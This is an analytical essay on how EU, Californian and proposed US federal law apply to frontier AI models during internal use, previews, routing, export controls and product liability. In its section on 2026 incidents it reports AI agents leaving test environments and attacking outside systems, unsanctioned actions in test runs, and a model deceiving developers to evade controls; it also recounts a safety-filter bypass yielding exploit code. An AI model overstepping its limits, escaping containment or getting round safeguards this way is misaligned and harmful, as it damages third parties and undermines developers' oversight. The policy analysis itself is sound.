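Theft is not release under any of these texts, since A has supplied nothing. California treats unauthorised access to the weights as a reportable safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so A would not have to report a theft of M's weights that had not yet harmed anyone. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition and gives developers 72 hours to report. That seems better, because a warning is most useful before anyone gets hurt.

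### The EU exception for research

The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Under that wording, M is not legally a general-purpose model during its training, and may not be one during A's two months of internal use.

But the Commission treats M's lifecycle as starting with pre-training, and A may have to notify officials before training ends. This is odd, because by definition the general-purpose model does not exist yet, but the two rules are consistent if the notice concerns a model that A intends to release. On that reading, A has to assess M's risks during development because it will later supply M to others. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) separates this duty from the harder question of whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company.

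A's duties therefore depend on its plans. If A intended from the start to keep M for its own engineers, it could reasonably argue that it had nothing to notify. If it changed its mind after a year, it would have to assess M before release, but the assessment would come too late to prevent anything that went wrong during that year. Internal use can last a long time even when the developer plans a release. For example, OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it.

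It is also unclear how much ordinary work a company can do with a research model before the model loses the exception. The article refers to models used for research, while recital 97, which is only a guide to interpretation, refers to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. If A's engineers study M while its finance department uses M to prepare the accounts, M might qualify under the article's wording but not under the recital's.

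### Whether the Act covers a model that stays inside

The argument that the Act excludes internal models starts with its article on scope. That article covers companies that place general-purpose models on the market, and companies that place AI systems on the market or put them "into service". Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's own use in the EU. Lawmakers used this wider phrase only for systems, which suggests that they meant to exclude internal use of models.

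Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, sets out the argument on the other side:

1. To do useful work inside A, M needs an interface, tools and permissions, which make it part of a system.
2. When A supplies that system to its own staff in the EU, it puts the system into service.
3. Under recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service has also placed the model on the market.
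4. A has therefore placed M on the market, although it has no customers.

The third step is weaker than it looks, because the same recital excludes models used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Most of the dispute is therefore about what counts as "essential". If M runs the billing for A's chat app, A could hardly provide the app without it. If M helps to train its own successor, it is connected to a product, but only a future one, and A could say that people would have done the same research without M, only more slowly.

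Pistillo also argues from the law's purpose. If the Act covered internal systems but not the general-purpose models in them, it would apply to a company's narrow tools and miss its most capable models, which would be strange for a law concerned with systemic risk. A court might still accept that result, since lawmakers gave general-purpose models a separate and in some ways lighter set of rules.

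The Act is also limited by geography. A's engineers in Dublin are using M in the EU, while those in San Francisco are not. But the Act also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, so it might apply if the San Francisco office ran M and sent the results to Dublin. Pistillo considers the meaning of "in the Union" unsettled.

Even if the Act generally covers internal use, two exemptions could exclude some of it. The first covers research, testing and development before a company releases a model or puts it into service. Apollo Research reads this exemption as ending when staff start to use the model, since that is already a kind of deployment. The second covers models and systems that a company specifically develops and uses for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". M doesn't qualify because A built it to sell, but a model trained only to automate AI research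 might.

To decide such cases, Pistillo borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law between scientific research and product-oriented research. Under that law, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, while scaling up a production process counts as product-oriented. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the fault would be exempt, but thousands of agents improving A's next product would not.

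The analogy is useful, but no court has to follow it, and EU data protection law offers a different one. Its preamble gives scientific research a broad meaning that includes technological development and privately funded work. A developer would prefer this broader meaning.

The Act probably covers M during internal use if A's European staff rely on it to run a service, but probably not if A confines M to research teams in the United States. Much of what frontier developers do with their best models falls between these two cases.

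### Mythos Preview

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 fell between internal use and public sale. The company announced that the model's hacking abilities threatened cybersecurity worldwide. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reports that Anthropic gave a preview to a small group of mainly American companies so that they could repair their software first. CEPS (2026), a think tank in Brussels, lists Amazon, Apple and Nvidia among the companies that gained access through this programme, Project Glasswing.

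This was very probably deployment under California's definition, which doesn't require access to be public. The partners were third parties, and they were using the model to find flaws in real software.

Whether Mythos counts as released in the EU depends on where Anthropic supplied it. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, said the EU had no say because Anthropic had not released Mythos on the market, according to The Decoder. She is right if every user was in the United States. But all three named companies operate in Europe, and if one of them let an engineer in Munich use Mythos through Anthropic's service, Anthropic had arguably supplied the model for use on the EU market. It would not matter that the group was small or that the preview was free.

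The law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* considers a different case, in which someone hacks systems in the EU using a model that its developer has blocked there. CMS finds it unclear whether the rule on outputs would then bring the model under the Act. It thinks Anthropic could probably rely on the exemption for research and testing before release. That exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but CMS doubts that Glasswing was such a test. This view is generous to Anthropic, because companies repairing software that their customers depend on look more like users than researchers.

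Because of this uncertainty, the Commission spent weeks trying to get access to Mythos. In May its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, promised that it would get access "if needed" once its enforcement powers began in August, IAPP reported. The Commission announced an agreement with Anthropic on 1 June, according to PPC Land (2026). By September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing a later model, Mythos 5, but TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* points out that neither side had said which configuration the agency had. Officials testing a version with extra safeguards would learn little about the version that partners use.

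### The 30-day period in the United States

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, treats government access and partner access as separate stages. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for models that the NSA designates. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. Under the order's wording, this period ends when partners get the model, although some summaries say it ends at public release. Under such a framework, Anthropic could have shown Mythos Preview to the government before Amazon or Apple had it.

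A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Even 30 days is long enough for a developer that changes its model weekly to make four updates. A might give the government M on 1 September and give partners a version from 30 September. The order does not specify whether the two versions have to match.

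The order also bars using this part of it to create a compulsory licence or approval, so a developer could refuse access and release its model anyway. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Skadden, warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that a developer that doesn't take part may find it harder to win government contracts or to become a trusted partner itself. A company with large federal customers may therefore feel pressure to give access.

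Government access does not count as deployment in California if its main purpose is evaluation. It would count if agencies began using the model for their own defence. The order also encourages this use, and mentions rural hospitals and community banks as possible users. A developer could therefore move from testing to deployment without giving the model to any private company, and California would require a transparency report first.

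### American rules on internal use

California regulates internal use directly. A large frontier developer must explain in its published framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. It must also send a summary of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) says the summaries are usually due every three months, though a developer can set another reasonable schedule in writing. The law does not require a public report on a model until the developer deploys it.

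New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely resemble the California law. The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing new duties on developers in the same areas, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names all three laws as targets of that provision. But the bill would create similar federal duties. Large developers would have to explain how they decide whether to use a model internally and send the Under Secretary for AI Security a summary of the risks every three months or on another agreed schedule. A licensed outside body would also examine internal use at the largest companies and report at least every six months.

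The bill goes further than the state law by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to prison.

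These orders could be narrow. For example, the Secretary might let A's staff keep using M for accounting but forbid them to use it to develop its successor. By default, an order on M would also cover fine-tuned versions of M and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs, so A could not avoid the order by distilling M.

It is unclear whether the bill covers models still in training. The bill defines a foundation model as one that somebody makes available or uses in commerce, and an unfinished checkpoint is arguably neither made available nor used in commerce. Congress presumably means to include unfinished models, since the Secretary can restrict "development", but the definition could state this explicitly.

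If A is a large company and planned all of M's training from the start, the main steps would have these consequences for it.

| Step | EU AI Act | California's law | FRONTIER Act, if it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | A notifies the Commission if it intends to release M | A is a frontier developer | A is a frontier developer |
| Internal use | Depends on the purpose and the place | A sends risk summaries to the state | A sends risk summaries; the Secretary can intervene |
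| Government test | Probably not release | Not deployment | Not deployment |
| Partners' access | Release, if A supplies any partner in the EU | A publishes a transparency report | A publishes a report, or sends it only to the Under Secretary if security requires confidentiality |
| Public sale | Release, if it has not happened already | A new report only if M has changed substantially | A publishes any report that it held back |

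### The incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 put these rules under pressure. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that in mid-July an autonomous agent built on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports more than 700 agents, apparently because it counts each running copy, while Boursorama counts the whole system as one agent. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. In October, its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described unintended actions on real websites during both evaluations and internal use.

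The UK government's AI Security Institute had similar trouble when it ran a fictional cybersecurity exercise 122 times with agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. It found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs, Euronext reports. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

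Some lawyers argue that the EU AI Act does not apply to models in testing. A Commission official accepted this in October but said, in remarks quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, that the Act begins to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face.

This position is hard to derive from the definitions. A company places a model on the market by supplying it, and when a model escapes, nobody has supplied it. The official's version would also make the Act apply too late, because the important failure is inadequate containment before the escape, when under that version the rules do not yet apply.

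The Commission has a better argument if the model was already on the market. Its rule treats one pre-training run as one model, so an unreleased version may belong to a model that Europeans have used for months. The provider's continuous duty to assess systemic risks would then cover its own tests, whether or not an escape counts as a release. The EU outcome for the developers' tests would therefore depend on what counts as the same model. A model from an entirely new pre-training run would be much harder to include.

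The same argument could apply to the British tests, because the developers would still have duties for models they had released in the EU even though the institute ran the tests. For Anthropic's internal use, the Commission could also argue that the work was essential to a product. The Medicare breach has no obvious connection to Europe unless the model behind the agent was on the EU market. Even then, officials would have to explain why harm in Australia was a systemic risk for the EU.

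In California, the main question is whether these events were "critical safety incidents". A loss of control qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm qualifies if it results from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. No reported harm from these incidents approaches either threshold. A developer would also have to report a model that deceived the developer to get around its controls, if the deception revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk. That might cover an agent that hid its escape, but not one that simply found an open connection.

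The FRONTIER Act would require a report on any "loss of control" of a frontier model, even if it caused no injury. The act does not define the phrase, but an agent that leaves its test environment and attacks a third party seems a clear case, if its model is above the compute threshold.

The EU found it easier to get reports than to make sense of them. On 31 July, Commission officials said both companies had informed them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained to TNW that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Both statements can be true if the Commission did not tell Parliament. In November, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still had no overall picture and had heard of some cases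 from the press. Some companies did not know what their own agents were doing.

The Commission could act on this only from 2 August, when its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began. It sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, then asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

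Bloomberg's unnamed sources described the possible charge as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This is a more promising basis than the escape itself, because it concerns what the companies did or failed to do beforehand. It would also help that both companies have signed the EU's code of practice, which commits them to continue developing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. But the code cannot extend the Act to models that the Act leaves out.

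### How early the rules should start

The July attacks are the best argument for regulating before release. The agents attacked other companies while the developers were still testing them, so a duty that began with the first sale would have come too late. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, told TNW that companies should act to prevent harm and not only correct it afterwards. The most capable models are also often not yet available to outsiders. If they help build their successors, a mistake inside the company may carry over into models that millions of people use later.

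Virkkunen has said that a company should not put a system on the market if the company itself calls it very dangerous, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. That is reasonable advice about sales, but a company could follow it and still let its own staff use the system, and internal use is where European law is least certain to apply.

The case against early regulation is that research produces many models that never matter. A might train hundreds of small models to find out how to train M. If each needed a file and an assessment, A would do fewer experiments, including experiments on safety. Universities and small companies would find the paperwork harder than A would. Officials would also hold early details of unreleased models, which thieves and foreign governments would want. The White House made a broader objection in a social media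 post quoted by King & Spalding, saying that government oversight of models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

A badly designed duty could also discourage testing. If a model that escaped during a test came under the full EU rules, while an untested model stayed outside them, a cautious lawyer might advise A to run fewer difficult tests. The law should make it safer for A to test M under good containment than to leave M's abilities unknown.

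These objections are much stronger against licensing all research than against limiting what an experimental model can access. The chemicals rule that Pistillo describes offers a starting point, because it favours research under controlled conditions. A could train and study M in isolation without asking for permission. Before connecting M to the internet, customers' data or the systems that run its business, A would have to assess the risks, test the barriers and make sure someone could stop every running copy. The duty would apply only to models near the frontier, so it would not affect most researchers.

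Checking the isolation is the difficult part. OpenAI's agent got out of an environment that was supposed to confine it, so a developer's own assurance is not enough. An outside team could try to break out of the test environment before A put M inside it, just as companies already hire people to attack their networks.

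## Products that share a model, and products that mix several

Once M is on sale, customers can use it through three products, two from A and one from B. A could also offer several models under one name and let software choose among them. The mismatch between names and models matters most when a developer publishes a safety result or an official orders something off the market, because other people have to work out what the name covers.

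### One model under two names

In November 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as "models", then explained that they were "the same underlying model". A "model" on Anthropic's price list is therefore a trained model with a particular set of safeguards and access rules.

Even the names do not fully identify the configurations, so a customer who knew only the name could not tell which requests the filters would block. At the June launch of version 5, Anthropic planned to give some biology researchers a version with the cybersecurity safeguards but without the biology and chemistry ones. The launch page calls this version Fable 5 in one passage and Mythos 5 in another. Cybersecurity partners were to use a Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), described Mythos 5 only as the same model "without those safety classifiers".

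Access rules make it even harder to separate a product from its model. Help Net Security reports that organisations normally need vetting to use Mythos 5.2, but not if they use it through Claude Security. If a law reserved Mythos for vetted organisations, officials would have to decide whether Claude Security's customers were using Mythos or only a code scanner. The better test is probably whether customers can send the model their own requests, since that would let them use it for an attack.

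### Several models behind one name

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, the name covered a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chose between them. The router's choice depended on how difficult a conversation was, which tools it needed, and whether the user had asked for careful thought. Smaller models took over when a user reached a usage limit. Unlike the router in a mixture-of-experts model, this one chose between complete models.

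The router affected how capable GPT-5 seemed to customers. The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the router had broken for part of the previous day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". For developers using OpenAI's programming interface, "gpt-5" meant the reasoning model alone, so testing it did not show what ChatGPT users were getting.

Routing also makes it harder to state how safe a product is. If the router sends a share r of requests to the reasoning model, the product's overall failure rate is

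p = (1 − r) × p_fast + r × p_reasoning

Suppose the fast model gives a harmful answer to 4% of risky requests and the reasoning model to 1%, and that both models receive equally risky requests. If the reasoning model gets 20% of them, the product fails on 3.4%. If it gets 60%, the product fails on 2.2%. OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as users switching models by hand, so the product's failure rate could change while both models stayed the same.

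Compute thresholds apply to each model separately, so one product can contain a frontier model and several smaller ones. A transparency report on the frontier model need not cover the small model that answers after a user reaches the usage limit.

Anthropic's fallback to older models uses routing as a safeguard. When Fable 5's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to distil the model, Opus 4.8 answered instead and the software notified the user. Most sessions involved no fallback, and in those Anthropic considered Fable's performance effectively the same as Mythos's.

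An average over all sessions is a poor guide to particular kinds of work, though. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an account of independent tests, reports a fallback rate of 100% on one benchmark, ProgramBench. The resulting score therefore reflects Opus 4.8's performance, at least in part. Because of such fallbacks, several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable. Some also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic would have stored them.

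The mix of models also changes between versions. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security, so the older models behind the Fable name now answer less often. The results of an outside test from September may therefore not apply to the November product, even on questions that both main models answer the same way.

### One model in many companies' products

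Other companies' products can contain the same model. GitHub added Fable 5 to Copilot, its coding assistant, where customers choose from a menu of models (GitHub, 2026). AWS sold Fable 5 through two of its services. Legion LegalTech, an American company, built a legal platform on Fable 5.

A developer's safeguards can change the terms of these products. Anthropic stores all requests to Fable 5 and the model's answers for up to 30 days to look for misuse, even when customers reach the model through another company. GitHub had promised Copilot customers that nobody would retain their data when they used other Claude models, so it switched Fable 5 off by default for business customers until an administrator accepted the retention. Two employees using Copilot could therefore have different privacy terms if they picked different models.

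GitHub chooses which models to offer and Anthropic runs the misuse filters, so neither company can describe the whole product without information from the other. The same is true of A and B. A can report how often M gives dangerous answers in A's tests, but B decides what instructions, documents and tools M gets in B's product.

### What a safety report describes

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed "model cards", short documents to accompany a trained model, listing its intended uses and its test results for different groups of people. As developers added filters and tools, some began to publish "system cards" instead. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic called its 2024 report on Claude 3 a model card and its 2025 report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet a system card.

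Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro includes "product-level mitigations such as safety filtering" among the safeguards it lists. Google offers the model in its Gemini app, in search and to outside developers. Those developers can adjust some of the filters, so the same card covers products with different protections.

A reader needs to know which configuration produced each result. The table gives some examples from developers' publications.

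| Published result | What the developer tested | What customers use |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's level of misaligned behaviour "will be similar" to Mythos 5's | Mythos 5 | Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 answering some requests |
| Fable 5 made no progress on offensive cyber tasks | Fable 5, set to block requests without a fallback | Fable 5, usually with the fallback |
| Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% of a set of known software flaws | Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled | Opus 5.5 with safeguards |
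| GPT-5 made fewer factual errors than earlier models | The fast model (26% fewer than GPT-4o) and the reasoning model (65% fewer than o3) | In ChatGPT, whichever model the router chose |

Anthropic's inference from Mythos 5 to Fable 5 is fairly safe because the two share a model, and Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, which answered the remaining requests, had a similar level of misaligned behaviour. The cyber result shows only that the classifiers caught the test requests. Opus 4.8 normally answers the requests they catch, so the product's risk also depends on how much help Opus 4.8 gives.

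Anthropic's system card for version 5.1 names the configuration in each section. It uses Mythos to show the model's underlying abilities and Fable to show what the public gets. But Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as relaxing "certain" safeguards and in another as having none. The tests may therefore have used a version with fewer safeguards than vetted customers get, in which case the results may not show how those customers' version behaves.

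Some products have appeared without any report. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said that it would not publish a system card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Johannes Heidecke, who led safety work at the company, argued that GPT-4.1 added no new ways of interacting with a model and was less intelligent than o3. His argument is reasonable about the worst a model could do, since o3 had its own assessment, but weaker about how a model behaves, because a less intelligent model may also refuse fewer dangerous requests.

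Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 as an "experimental" model and published its model card about three weeks later. In August, 60 British members of parliament accused the company of breaking its international safety commitments, which Google denied. OpenAI's deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, also came out about three weeks before its system card. It ran on an early version of o3, which OpenAI did not release under its own name until April, so the product was in use for two months before the model had its own report.

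The reporting duty in California's law, in force since January 2026, does not depend on whether a company calls a model "frontier" or a release a "preview". But the law would not require a report on a new product that used an unchanged model, even if the product gave that model much more dangerous tools.

### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June it received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, restricting access to both models for foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

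Bloomberg obtained the letter, and its report, carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), quotes the central requirement. Anthropic needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer "the Mythos or Fable models" to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Another passage, quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, gives the full names, "Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". The order therefore identified two models by their product names and restricted certain transactions with a class of people, without singling out dangerous outputs.

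That left open what counted as exporting a model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things such an order might control, with very different effects.

| What the order controls | Whom it would mainly stop | Would a better filter solve the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anthropic's foreign staff who handle them | No |
| Dangerous outputs | Foreign users who obtain such outputs | Yes, if it works well enough |
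| Any access to the running model | Every foreign user | Only if officials then lift the order |

Weights fit export law most easily, because anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. But Claude's users never receive the weights. The law firm Mayer Brown reads the letter to mean that remote access counts as a "release" of the model. Its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had taken the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that House members thought the department lacked that power.

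The department could answer that outsiders can distil a model through its answers, so access gives away some of the technology. Harvard Law Review compares this with the existing rule for software. Showing a program's source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export, but supplying the version that a computer runs does not, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation hardly makes a chatbot's answer an export. This seems the stronger argument about the existing rules, though it does not show that controlling access would be a bad policy.

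On 26 June the government relaxed the order with a second letter, which removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. For the next four days, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could work with Mythos 5 but not with Fable 5, even though both were the same underlying model and Fable 5 was more heavily safeguarded.

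This makes some sense as a control on products, because officials had approved a list of Mythos customers, whereas Fable was for the general public and depended on its filters to prevent misuse. It would make no sense as a control on weights, because anyone with the weights of one product has the weights of the other.

Those filters were also the reason for the dispute. Amazon researchers had found a way round them that made Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the method made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that the method exposed nothing unique to Fable. In the company's tests, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the method more than 99% of the time. The government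 lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

The order named models, its wording covered access to them, and the remedy was a change to a filter. A bypass of Fable's filters was a weak reason to suspend Mythos, because Mythos users already had the abilities those filters were meant to block. The government might still have worried about which foreigners were using Mythos, but a better filter on Fable would not have addressed that.

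Members of Congress were unsure how many models were involved. On 18 June, four House members, including Obernolte and Lieu, wrote to Lutnick about a measure that "concerned a single AI model", although their subject line named both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Their letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asked whether the dangerous ability was unique to one model and what distinctions the department was drawing. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order had not needed review by other agencies.

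The order applied only to Anthropic, but it affected every product that used Fable. GitHub removed Fable 5 from all versions of Copilot on 12 June but kept Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, so Copilot remained available with a smaller choice of models. Legion had fewer alternatives, and it sued the government on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes its complaint that Fable was "integral to building and operating its platform".

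Meanwhile, Opus 4.8 stayed online. It had been answering the requests that Fable's classifiers flagged, so customers could still get much the same answers to the requests Anthropic considered most risky, and mainly lost Fable's help with everything else.

A clearer order would have specified separately who could hold the weights, who could use the hosted model, and which safeguards each group's version needed. Commerce could then have restricted the public version, without cutting off vetted users, until the new filter was ready. It would also have been harder to argue that the same model under a new name fell outside the order.

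### Treating the app as a product

In a product liability case, a court decides whether a product was defective and injured someone, so it does not have to decide which model is at the frontier. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or on the developer's servers. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

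This suits products that contain several models. Someone injured by a routed chatbot could sue over the chatbot as a whole, without first proving which model had answered. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include the router's logs. In the invented case, B would be the manufacturer of its product. A could also be liable if M was a defective component and A had agreed to its integration.

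Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It cannot use that defence for a defect caused by an update within its control, so A would be liable for defects that its weekly updates introduce. The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, but an update that substantially modifies an older product makes it count as a new one.

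The hardest question is whether a bad answer is a defect. The directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a skin reaction, but the court held that inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its maker could argue that the harm came from information, and the injured person could reply that the software had malfunctioned. The reply seems stronger for software, because the developer designed and tested the process that generated the answer, but the courts have not yet settled the question.

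American courts have drawn a similar line. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book were not a product, and rejected a product liability claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. In 2020 another appeals court held that an algorithm for assessing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. In 2023 a federal judge in California considered social media features, such as parental controls and age checks, one by one.

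*Garcia v. Character Technologies* applied this distinction to a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had spent months talking to characters on the Character.AI app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. The judge also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component, the language model.

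The judge ruled before trial, so Garcia had not yet had to prove her allegations. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review the judge's reasoning. A 2025 Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would resolve the question by declaring AI systems to be products under federal law.

The table compares what product liability and the frontier rules can do in several cases.

| Case | EU product liability | Frontier model rules |
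|---|---|---|
| A small companion chatbot contributes to a teenager's death | Can compensate the family if the app was defective | Usually do not apply to a model that small |
| A router sends a user in crisis to a weaker model | Covers the product as a whole | Apply only to the models that qualify |
| M could help someone make a pathogen, but nobody has tried | No injury, so no claim | Require A to assess the risk |
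| An internal agent damages another company's systems | Probably no claim, because the directive excludes business property | May apply, depending on the law |
| A chatbot falsely calls someone a criminal | Does not cover damage to reputation | Do not apply to this kind of harm |

Product law covers design choices that have little to do with a model's abilities, such as letting children talk to a flirtatious character late at night. It also covers companies that never trained a model. But compensation is a poor remedy for the catastrophes that frontier laws are meant to prevent, because a company could not afford to compensate for thousands of deaths and money would not undo them.

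Model rules are better suited to a fault that many products share. If M readily explains how to attack a power grid, one assessment by A could find the problem before it reaches A's two products and B's. Lawsuits would come later, one product at a time, and B's customers might not know that their product had the same fault as A's.

The two kinds of law can also support each other. Under the directive, a court presumes a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. So if A skipped a risk assessment that the AI Act required, an injured customer might win more easily. A would probably reply that the duty concerned the model, while the customer was suing over an app. A court would then have to decide whether a safety rule for the model counts as a safety rule for the app.

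## Attaching the rules to the developer instead of the model

Regulating the company instead of its models or products could avoid many disputes about where one model or product ends and the next begins. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes this for the largest AI developers. Its sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. American law already regulates many banks and insurers this way, with duties that depend partly on the company's size.

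The proposal covers both what brings a developer under the law and what duties follow, and a legislature could adopt either part without the other. For example, a law could select companies by the models they have trained but regulate their conduct as a whole, or select them by their spending but set rules for each of their models.

### The argument for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument runs roughly as follows:

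1. The risks of frontier AI arise from everything a developer does, and not only from the properties of its models.
2. Models change too fast to be a stable unit of regulation, while companies change slowly.
3. Few companies work at the frontier, and officials can easily identify them.
4. The law should therefore apply to large developers and cover their activities as a whole.

Some dangers would not show up in any test of a model. A foreign government might steal a powerful training method and use it to build a dangerous model of its own, or a badly vetted employee might sabotage a developer's safety systems. Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models that might each pass their own assessments: one is a skilled agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and the other is weaker but has that knowledge.

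Some supporters of developer-based rules compare AI developers to banks rather than drug makers. A drug rarely becomes riskier after it ships, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. The comparison fits a model that the developer runs on its own servers and updates every week. It fits published weights less well, because the developer can no longer change the copies other people hold.

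These examples support duties that cover the whole company, but they do not determine what should trigger those duties. A law could apply to any company that had trained one model above a compute threshold and still regulate the company's hiring, security and governance. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such a law could be a sensible intermediate step. Their case for a trigger based on spending therefore depends mainly on the other two premises.

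They list questions that a compute threshold will eventually raise as the technology changes. If a model keeps learning from its users after release, does the compute used to run it count as training? If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train an equally capable model below the threshold, does the law cover the new model too? States could answer these questions differently, so a model might be a frontier model in one state but not in another. A company's yearly spending changes more slowly than the technology, and legislators without technical training can understand it.

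A company trigger also makes it less important to decide what counts as a new model. In the invented case, company A would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in the models it was training, storing or deploying. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to add substantial capability or risk, whether A called the result an update, a new model or a new product. This would avoid having to decide whether 52 weekly updates had produced one model or several, but someone would still have to judge what was "major". A separate draft bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), requires each large developer to explain how it determines when a model or system "is substantially modified", which again raises the question of what counts as a new model, although less depends on the answer.

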